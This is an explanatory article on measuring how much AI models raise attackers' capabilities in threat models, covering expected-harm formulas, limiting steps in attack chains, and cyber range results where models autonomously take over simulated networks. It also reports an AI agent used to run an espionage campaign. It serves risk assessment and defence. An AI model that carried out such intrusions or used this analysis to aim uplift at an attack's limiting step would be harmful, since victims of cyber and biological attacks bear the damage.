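# Marginal Capability Uplift in Threat Modelling: When a Small Gain in One Attacker Skill Should Change a Risk Assessment

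## What uplift means and how it enters a threat model

Marginal capability uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than without it. When a developer, a regulator or a security team examines a new model, testers may find that it makes some attackers somewhat better at one task, such as writing malicious code or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. An assessor then has to decide whether this changes the risk assessment. It may not, because an attack has many steps and the same attackers may still fail at another one. In other circumstances, a gain of the same size can change the assessment a great deal.

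### Threat models, baselines and marginal risk

A threat model sets out who might attack, what steps they would take, how often they would try, how likely they would be to succeed and how much harm they would do. AI developers adopted threat modelling from cyber security and national security. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends combining two approaches. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how an AI model might help someone cause it, or start from what the model can do and ask how someone might misuse it.

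Assessors measure uplift against a baseline, which is the set of tools, information and skills they assume the attacker has in the comparison case. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI models, for example by assuming the technology of a fixed past year. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available. The same model can show large uplift against a pre-AI baseline and almost none against a post-AI baseline.

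Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with the model and the baseline, while absolute risk is the total from all causes. An assessor needs to track both. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, treats the net added risk of a release as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single release, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that absolute risk can rise undetected across the whole field when baselines shift.

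*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The word "uplift" has several senses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. A threat model needs a definition close to this one because it includes both a person and a baseline for comparison. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors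 with harmful tasks. It also reports that OpenAI has used the word for one model version's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison. "Uplift" also implies a gain, although an experiment may find that a tool made no difference or worsened people's performance.

### Capability, uplift and harm

A model's capabilities, what a person can do with the model, and how much harm that adds to the world are separate quantities, and a measurement of one does not reliably predict the others.

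A virology test shows how much a model's score on its own can differ from the score of a novice using one. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, novices using models scored 28%, and human experts averaged 22%. The comparison is rough, since the scores come from different studies and the experts took only portions of the test.

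Performance at a laboratory bench is even harder to predict from a test score. Active Site, another non-profit, ran the first randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial neither shows that the models hindered participants nor rules out a modest benefit.

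The models in that trial are also out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave better advice. This finding is about what the models can do, and only another trial with human participants could show whether novices would now complete more of the tasks.

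A novice who completed every laboratory task would still need intent, materials and success at each later step to cause harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, call capabilities only the source of risk and argue that assessments based on capability alone often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm occurs. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, likewise treats a model's risk as changing with the conditions of its deployment.

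To measure the human part, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their uplift ratio divides people's performance with the model by their performance alone, so a ratio of 1 means no gain and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. If people alone score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is a sensible warning but an incomplete measure of risk, because the ratio is infinite whether performance rises from 0% to 1% or from 0% to 90%, and it doesn't account for how many people will try.

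### Expected harm

Expected harm puts a gain in skill and a change in damage on one scale. It is the average harm over a period, usually a year, that a threat model implies. For one kind of attack,

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success, in a unit such as dollars or deaths. (Where several steps must all succeed, P is itself a product of step probabilities.) Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula for the misuse of AI and take the added harm as the difference between two cases:

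ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Subscript 1 marks the case with the model, and subscript 0 marks the baseline. If a threat model covers several kinds of attack, the assessor calculates the difference for each and adds the differences together.

Suppose that 20 attackers make 10 attempts each per year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $100,000 in harm. Expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $1 million a year. Now suppose a new model raises these figures to 25 attackers, 12 attempts each, and a 6% success rate. Expected harm becomes 300 × 0.06 × $100,000, or $1.8 million a year, so the model has added $800,000. A test of attackers' skill would measure only the rise in the success rate, which on its own adds $200,000.

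Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm in the AI case by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public interface. The factor is lower if the developer restricts access, and it can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

The formula yields only an average, and very different risks can have the same average. A figure of $1 million a year might mean a hundred thefts of $10,000 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster (again, invented figures). The formula also needs data, which can be scarce. For cyber crime, Anterola and colleagues could base the total harm on published estimates, though they had to supply many other values by their own judgment. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support a figure.

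### The routes by which a model changes risk

The number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, so a model can raise expected harm in four ways. It can enable attackers who previously lacked a necessary skill, save labour so that each attacker tries more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or increase the harm per success, for instance by putting richer victims within reach.

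*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) names these changes. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, and efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the probability of success. In the invented example above, they are 1.5 and 1.2, which multiply to the overall factor of 1.8. Target uplift means attackers can go after larger and better-defended victims, and the study gives no simple equation for it.

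Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and Murray and colleagues use this to calculate each factor's share of an increase. In the example, growth in the number of attackers accounts for about 38% of the rise, and increases in attempts per attacker and the success rate account for about 31% each.

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above a baseline of negligible AI use. None of the four factors stood out as the main contributor across the set. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because of a lack of infrastructure and the risk of detection by the police.

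These results are weak evidence about the real world. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, while language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the full set. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The structure is more useful than the values, and it also shows a link between the routes, since a higher chance of success may attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

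### Kinds of attacker

A threat model has to name its attackers, because the same model may help one and do nothing for another. A rough division is enough for most purposes:

- Novices have little relevant training and few resources.
- Skilled individuals know the field but work alone.
- Organised groups, such as ransomware gangs, can divide the labour and buy what they lack.
- States have money, staff, equipment and time.

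Cyber security analysts use finer scales. Murray and colleagues use one that runs from OC1, amateur attempts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anterola and colleagues adapt this scale into five attacker tiers. In their calculations, AI increases the number of attempts, and for the three lowest tiers it also raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Prior knowledge explains much of the difference. Advice adds nothing for a skilled person who already knows it, while a novice may gain from it and then fail at a later step. Users also differ in whether they notice a wrong answer. An Active Site researcher told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers, which doomed the participants' efforts. An expert would presumably have caught more of these errors.

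Attackers with more resources, however, can gain more from AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the uplift from AI "uneven" in January 2024 and rated it separately for highly capable states, for a middle group that included organised crime, and for less-skilled hackers. In May 2025 the NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to use the full potential of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt existing models. That forecast may already be out of date. The title of a later NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), indicates that the agency's view has changed considerably.

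Records of misuse suggest that less-skilled attackers have gained as well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users employed an average of about 16 distinct attack techniques and the most skilled about 20, and that AI now carried out work inside compromised networks that had once required technical knowledge. Anthropic's own scoring system rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail, and a count of techniques does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how much harm they did.

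In biology, much of the argument concerns the number of capable attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that people with the motive for a biological attack rarely also have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that powerful AI will close this gap for malicious but otherwise average people and let experts do more damage than before. These two fears call for different threat models, because the first depends on how many novices become capable and the second on how much a few skilled people could add to the abilities they already have.

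### The order of an assessment

Assessors can overrate uplift by raising the risk rating whenever a model improves one skill, without considering the attacker's other obstacles. They can also underrate it by treating every small gain as negligible, even one at the point where most attacks fail or in a kind of attack that people attempt millions of times.

To guard against both, an assessor can proceed in this order:

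1. Divide the attack into the steps that must all succeed, and find the limiting step, the one that holds down the success or the number of attacks.
2. Check that judgment against what has stopped or slowed real attackers.
3. Choose the baseline.
4. Measure how much the model helps people of the kind named in the threat model.
5. Convert the measured gain into a change in expected harm.
6. Compare the result with an action level, the amount of added expected harm at which the assessor agreed, before the test, to act.

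## Dividing an attack into steps and finding the one that limits it

An attack chain is an ordered list of steps that must all succeed for an attack to succeed. Analysts usually build one from an existing catalogue. Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts cyber attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or taking data out of a network. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. For biology, Anterola and colleagues adapted a list from OpenAI into six broad stages, from ideation to evasion.

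Besides listing the steps of an attack, the assessor has to work out how they combine, because that changes both the arithmetic and the effect of a small gain in skill. In the simplest case, every step has to succeed, and the assessor multiplies the probabilities. But attackers may have more than one way past a step, and some steps limit how many attacks anyone can carry out in a year.

### Steps that must all succeed

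If an attack has n steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Since no probability can exceed 1, improving a step with probability p can multiply the success of the whole chain by at most 1/p. This maximum is the step's headroom.

The table divides an invented fraud into five steps. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if an AI model adds five percentage points to the step in that row alone.

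| Step | Chance of success | Headroom | Success of the whole fraud after the gain | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable victim | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Make contact | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Persuade the victim to pay | 0.05 | 20 | 3.0% | 100% |
| Get the payment past the bank's checks | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Move the money out of reach | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.6% | 8.3% |

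Without the model, about 1.5% of attempts succeed. Five extra points at persuasion double that to 3.0%, while five extra points at choosing a victim raise it only to about 1.6%. An assessor who averaged the five scores would miss the difference, because the average rises from 0.61 to 0.62 in both cases.

Persuasion is the limiting step. Even if a model made the other four steps succeed every time, only 5% of attempts would succeed, about 3.3 times as many as before. Raising the success rate of persuasion alone from 5% to about 17% would have the same effect. Murray and colleagues use the same reasoning to save effort. They do not subdivide a step that already has a very high success rate, because the extra detail would barely change the result.

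However, because the steps' probabilities multiply, a 10% proportional gain at any step raises the success of the whole fraud by 10%, whether persuasion goes from 0.05 to 0.055 or choosing a victim goes from 0.90 to 0.99. The limiting step matters partly because it has more room to improve. Persuasion could improve twentyfold, while choosing a victim can improve by only about 11%. The limiting step also matters because many kinds of help produce a larger proportional gain where success is rare. Adding five percentage points doubles a probability of 0.05 but raises one of 0.90 by only about 6%. Similarly, doubling the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) raises 0.05 to about 0.095 but 0.90 only to about 0.947.

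A model may follow neither pattern. If it prevented half the failures at a step, a success probability of 0.05 would rise to 0.525, and one of 0.90 would rise to 0.95. Assessors can't calculate which pattern is right, so they should measure the gain at the limiting step rather than reuse a figure from an easier one.

In economics, this idea comes from the O-ring model. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a product keeps its full value only if workers complete every task properly. Kremer measures a worker's skill as the average share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and he multiplies these shares together. The benefit of a slightly better worker at one task is therefore proportional to the skills at all the other tasks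 multiplied together, so firms with excellent staff elsewhere gain the most from filling the last position well.

The same reasoning explains why a fixed gain can help a capable attacker more. For the fraudster in the table, five percentage points at persuasion add about 1.5 successes per 100 attempts. Another fraudster, equally bad at persuasion, might manage each of the other four steps only 30% of the time. The same five points would add only 0.04 successes per 100 attempts for this person. Both fraudsters double their chance of success, but the first gains 37 times as many extra successes.

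Kremer also describes production in stages, where firms put their most skilled workers at the end because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. A fraudster who fails to move the money has wasted the work of finding and persuading a victim. Failures at a late step can therefore waste a lot of work even if most attempts at it succeed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for bottlenecks by the resources each step requires, including time, effort and knowledge.

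### Alternative routes

An attacker with two ways past a step fails at it only if both ways fail. If the routes have probabilities a and b, and they work independently, the chance of getting past the step is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the fraudster also has an accomplice inside the victim's company, who succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of obtaining the payment becomes 1 − (0.95 × 0.20), or 0.81, and 24% of frauds succeed. If a model then raises the success rate of persuasion from 5% to 10%, the chance of obtaining the payment rises only to 0.82. Without the accomplice, the same gain doubled the fraud's success rate, but now it raises that rate by only about 1%. Persuasion now matters very little, and moving the money is the limiting step.

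A model can also create the second route. In that case, a test of persuasion would show no uplift, even though the fraud would succeed 16 times as often as before. Testers who find a limiting step should therefore check both whether the model helps people perform it and whether it helps them avoid it.

The formula assumes that an attacker can try both routes. If the attacker can try only one per attack, Murray and colleagues instead use the chance of success for the chosen route. The formula also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently of each other. Two routes that each work half the time give a combined chance of 75% if they are independent, 50% if they work on exactly the same victims, and 100% if they work on entirely different victims.

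In biology, Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery as steps with several possible routes. If an assessor gives such a step a single small probability, the product of the step probabilities understates the attacker's chance of success. This weakens the common reassurance that better information cannot add much risk while the physical steps remain difficult. Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could switch routes, and Anterola and colleagues leave the question open.

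### Steps with limited capacity

Some steps limit the number of attacks rather than the chance that each succeeds. Suppose a gang's four steps can handle 200, 40, 12 and 90 attacks a year. The gang can complete 12, the smallest of these numbers. If a model raises the third step's capacity from 12 to 100, the gang can complete only 40, because the second step is now the limit. The third step's capacity has risen more than eightfold, but output has risen only a little over threefold. If the model had improved any other step instead, output would have stayed at 12.

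This differs from multiplying probabilities, where every gain helps at least a little. Probability and capacity can also interact. If the fraudster in the table makes 1,000 attempts in a year, about 25 reach the final step and 15 succeed. If the fraudster can try to move only 10 payments in that year, six succeed. Doubling the success rate of persuasion brings about 50 payments to the final step, but still only six succeed. Persuasion has the lowest probability in the chain, but the number of successful frauds is limited by how many payments the fraudster can try to move.

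An assessor also has to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success rate of preparatory steps to 100% and account for failure at those steps by lowering the number of attacks each person attempts per year.

In what economists call a Leontief structure, a production process uses inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits the output. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use this structure to study how firms divide work between people and AI. They find that the gains depend on both how many steps are suited to AI and whether those steps are next to each other. A firm may do best to give AI a step that a person does better, if that step is part of a longer run that AI can complete.

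If attackers benefit in the same way, as one case suggests they can, testing each step separately could miss some of the uplift. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the original account of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques and received the highest possible risk score, although dozens of medium-risk users in the study each used about as many. The main difference was that the attackers had built a system in which an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack in sequence and made decisions along the way.

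### When more capability means many more attacks

If attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* builds its forecasts on this observation. One possible restraint is a rate-limiting step, which becomes steeply harder as attackers do more of it. They may run out of easy victims, for example. The other is a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as prosecution or better security. The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if:

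1. it helps with all the rate-limiting steps;
2. no important thermostatic effect is at work; and
3. it does not help defenders to the same degree.

The institute applied these conditions to denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or service offline by flooding it with traffic. It expected little growth in floods of generic traffic, because attackers still need easily hijacked machines and profitable, unprotected targets, and AI does not greatly increase the supply of either. It expected more growth in attacks that imitate normal use of a website, because attackers have to adapt these to each victim and AI can do much of that work. Finding targets was a bottleneck for attacks on many small organisations but not for attacks on a few large ones.

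The institute's analysis of targeted phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to each recipient, shows why removing a skill bottleneck may not be enough to increase attacks. The institute thought AI agents could remove the bottlenecks in scams that seek money or personal information directly from the victim. It forecast an increase in such scams against large numbers of people, but little growth in those against a small number of valuable people, because the supply of targets would still be limited. Attacks that spread through an organisation's network have more difficult steps, and the institute thought a substantial increase in them might require AI with roughly the general abilities of a human expert. The espionage campaign of November 2025 suggests that agents could already do some of this work, though one campaign is not evidence of a large rise in attacks.

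These forecasts rest on judgment more than data. The Golden Gate Institute for AI worked with a panel of cyber security experts, but its *AI and Cybersecurity* describes the project as an early, partial draft, and the institute has published only two of the five planned attack analyses. The conditions are still useful as a checklist, though that doesn't establish that each one is necessary.

Attackers need help with every rate-limiting step only in special cases. If two steps in the gang's chain could each handle just 12 attacks a year, improving one would not increase the number of attacks. But in the original example, improving a single step raised output from 12 attacks a year to 40, which most people would call a large rise. The condition also doesn't cover attacks that become better without becoming more frequent. The companion page, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity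 Equilibrium*, lists improvements in quality among the most important effects of AI, partly because they help attackers without the extra activity that would attract attention.

A strong counter-reaction can hold attacks down but may come too late to prevent the harm. If attacks rise from 100 to 200 a month and defenders take six months to bring the rate back down, they will suffer up to 600 extra attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that organisations with weak security will probably invest more only after suffering substantial damage. A member of the institute's panel described how ransomware groups rush to use a new weakness that costs little to exploit and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. The average over several years may look stable even though many victims lost money in those weeks. Fear of retaliation is also a poor safeguard against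 a state at war, or against newly capable attackers who have little to lose.

If "the same degree" means that defenders' gains fully cancel attackers' gains, the condition about defenders is close to true by definition. If it means that both sides have access to equally useful tools, a large rise is still possible, because one side may use them better. The Golden Gate Institute for AI points out that defenders must test a change before they adopt it, since a faulty security tool can shut down their own business. Attackers can experiment freely, and the fastest of them can target the slowest defenders. Some tools do give defenders a head start, such as those that find flaws in software before its release.

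Even when defensive AI prevents some of the added harm from AI-enabled attacks, the remaining increase can be large. In their main cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from extra AI-enabled attacks at $67.9 billion a year. When they assumed that defensive AI prevented 75% of the portion caused by the two lowest tiers of attacker, $30.7 billion remained. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, so the calculation illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

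If an assessor finds that one of the three conditions fails, they have learned where a limit might be. They still need to estimate how large that limit is and how long it is likely to last before using it to dismiss a model's uplift.

### Correlated steps and a sevenfold discrepancy

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Assessors may have only an average for each step, taken across all attackers. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average at every step is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. The true success rate is about 30%, because 59% of the skilled attackers complete all five steps and almost none of the others do. Most attackers who reach the second step are skilled,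 so the success rate there is 82% rather than 50%.

Stating the kind of attacker removes much of this error. Anterola and colleagues propose doing so for biology, where a team that can complete one laboratory stage is more likely to complete the next. In their cyber model, they do not adjust the step probabilities for the attacker's skill or account for correlation between steps. A related problem arises when attackers use the same tactic several times, since a method that worked once may work again. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for one probability that covers every use of the tactic in the attack.

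Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the chance that a capable criminal group, assisted by AI, completes a takeover of a company's network. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 0.084. The other estimate, 0.60, comes from a test range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 out of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues note the roughly sevenfold difference and leave it as an open question.

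Several known problems explain part of the gap:

- The step probabilities come from Murray and colleagues' model of a ransomware attack on a small business, in which different steps are decisive. Varying the two most relevant probabilities moves the product between about 0.05 and 0.12.
- Every run on the test range uses the same fixed way into the network. If this makes the initial-access step unnecessary, the product rises from 0.084 to about 0.14.
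- Ten runs are a small sample. An exact 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 runs extends from about 0.26 to 0.88.

None of these closes the gap alone. If all of them narrow it, the product rises to about 0.19 and the test result falls to 0.26, which still leaves a gap of about 0.07. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that the test range is an imperfect guide to real crime.

The choice directly affects estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues used 0.60 for two kinds of attack on large organisations, which together contribute $18 billion a year to their total. Using 0.084 in the same formula would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

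Their chain also has no obvious limiting step. Apart from reconnaissance, which they set at 1, its seven steps have probabilities between 0.50 and 0.90, so perfecting any one of them could at most double the attack's chance of success. The overall probability is low because moderate chances of failure accumulate. Seven steps that each succeed 70% of the time give roughly 0.08, while seven that each succeed 93% of the time give 0.60. An assessor looking for a single bottleneck could dismiss each gain and miss the sevenfold increase from all of them together.

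### Missing steps, retries and purchased skills

A product covers only the steps on the list, so the estimate will be too high if the analyst leaves out a difficult one. The missing step may even be the one that limits the attack. The Golden Gate Institute for AI criticised a related analysis by Google DeepMind for omitting softer skills such as money laundering, which an attacker may need in order to profit from a technically successful attack.

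A long list of steps creates a different problem because small errors compound. If experts underestimate the probability of success at each of eight steps by 10%, the product will be only 43% of the true figure. Murray and colleagues also treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure. This leaves out partial successes, such as stealing half the intended data, and optional steps that improve the attacker's odds.

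Retries can change which step is limiting. The O-ring model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a class of jobs in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Some attack steps are like these jobs. If a fraudster can try to persuade ten victims for each completed fraud, and the attempts are independent, a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one success. Doubling the chance per attempt to 10% raises the overall chance to 65%, an increase of about 60%. With fifty attempts, the same improvement increases the overall chance by only about 8%.

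Repeated attempts are often not fully independent. A defence that blocks one attempt may block all the others for the same reason, and a failed attempt can alert the defender. Attempts against separate organisations are closer to independent if those organisations do not share information about attacks.

An attacker can also pay someone else to do a difficult step. One of the nine attacks that Murray and colleagues modelled begins with the attacker buying stolen login details. Where such a service is cheap and reliable, an AI model that teaches the same skill may add little to the chance of success. The attacker's budget might then be the limit, and a model that reduces costs could matter more than one that improves skill.

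### Unknown steps and additive scores

Multiplication has a further weakness, which is that one zero makes the product zero, even if it reflects only a lack of evidence. Anthropic avoided a purely multiplicative score for this reason. Guru and colleagues explain that traditional cyber risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas their score adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool. A multiplied score would be zero because the user has no harmful intent, although the model has supplied a dangerous capability. A criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim would also score zero.

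Addition suits Anthropic's purpose of deciding which users and techniques deserve attention. Guru and colleagues accept that the resulting scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A sum can also hide a limiting step, as the average did in the fraud example. For estimating expected harm, it is better to keep multiplying and enter a range for the uncertain step. Ten failures in ten trials, for instance, are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%.

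## What has limited real attackers

The assessor has to use evidence to work out which step limits a real attack. Useful evidence includes records of past failures, the cost and time of each step, interviews with people who have done the work, and tests that run an attack from beginning to end.

Records of failed attacks are the most direct evidence of what limited real attackers because they show where those attackers stopped. But they don't show whether the attackers could have completed the later steps, and the police may have ended a project that would otherwise have succeeded. The time and money spent on each step are easier to compare across many attacks, though an attacker may spend months on a step that rarely fails. Practitioners know workarounds that written accounts leave out, but they may have forgotten what stops a beginner. An end-to-end test shows whether a person or a model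 can complete all the steps in a row, but only under the conditions the testers set.

### What past cyber attacks cost

Google DeepMind's 2025 study of cyber attacks combined several of these methods. Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. People had asked models to research software flaws, write scripts, improve fraudulent emails and find sensitive documents in large collections. These records show what attackers wanted from AI, which may differ from what limited them.

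The team chose seven typical attack chains from these records and reports of past breaches: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on web applications, and attacks through flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 major attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses that a mid-level Google security expert would need for each phase without AI. The team priced labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

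| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Preparing the malicious tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivering them | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Establishing a lasting presence | 2 | 3.2% |
| Controlling the compromised systems | 3 | 6.4% |
| Achieving the aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% |

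If AI made preparing tools free, an attacker with these average costs could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making a lasting presence free to establish would allow only 3% more attacks. But costs varied widely between attacks, which the averages obscure. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 with SolarWinds excluded.

A bottleneck here is a resource-intensive phase, and an attack can have several; the 13 attacks had 34 in total. These phases are not necessarily where most attackers fail. The study could not easily show where they do, because it selected attacks with severe or potentially severe consequences and so left out attempts that failed early. The estimates also assume a competent professional, so they reveal little about novices, who might never complete a phase that takes a professional an afternoon.

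The team then gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The model solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion was fair for a model from early 2025, but later models are more capable.

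They also concluded that testers had neglected evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential. But they place these skills mainly in the phases of establishing a presence and controlling systems, which together made up less than 10% of the average cost. The model was therefore best at the work where it could save the least money. Cost may understate the value of evasion, though, since attackers can lose everything they have gained if defenders detect them.

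The chain ends once the attacker achieves the technical aim. It has no phase for negotiating a ransom, selling stolen data or laundering the proceeds, an omission that the Golden Gate Institute for AI criticised. A spy may not need these steps, but a criminal gang does, and if laundering is what limits the gang, cheaper malware will add less harm than the cost figures suggest. The team also describes no challenge that involved deceiving a person, although phishing is one of its seven chains.

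### Average progress and completed attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. Its range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of the range and never finished it. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

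Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, about two-thirds of the attack, but most of the improvement over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs that finished. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got.

Two models can also make similar average progress even though only one completes a run. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6, and completed 1 of 10 runs. To estimate the chance of a full takeover, an assessor should count completed runs. Average progress is more useful for tracking models that cannot yet finish, since it can rise for months while the completion rate stays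 at zero.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before.

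The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. Its failure was not evidence that it would struggle with the industrial equipment, though a tester could easily misread it that way.

Testers may know where a model stopped but not why. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that such a stall could mean the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by starting new runs just before the difficult step. If the model then completed that step, the problem would be sustaining the plan.

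A model may also run out of budget. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A run of this length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a serious attacker could afford to continue.

The Last Ones is an easier target than a defended network. It has no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI deliberately included a route to takeover, and each run begins after the attacker has gained access. Anterola and colleagues still consider it the best public proxy for the kind of autonomous attack that developers' safety thresholds describe.

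### A test on a better-protected network

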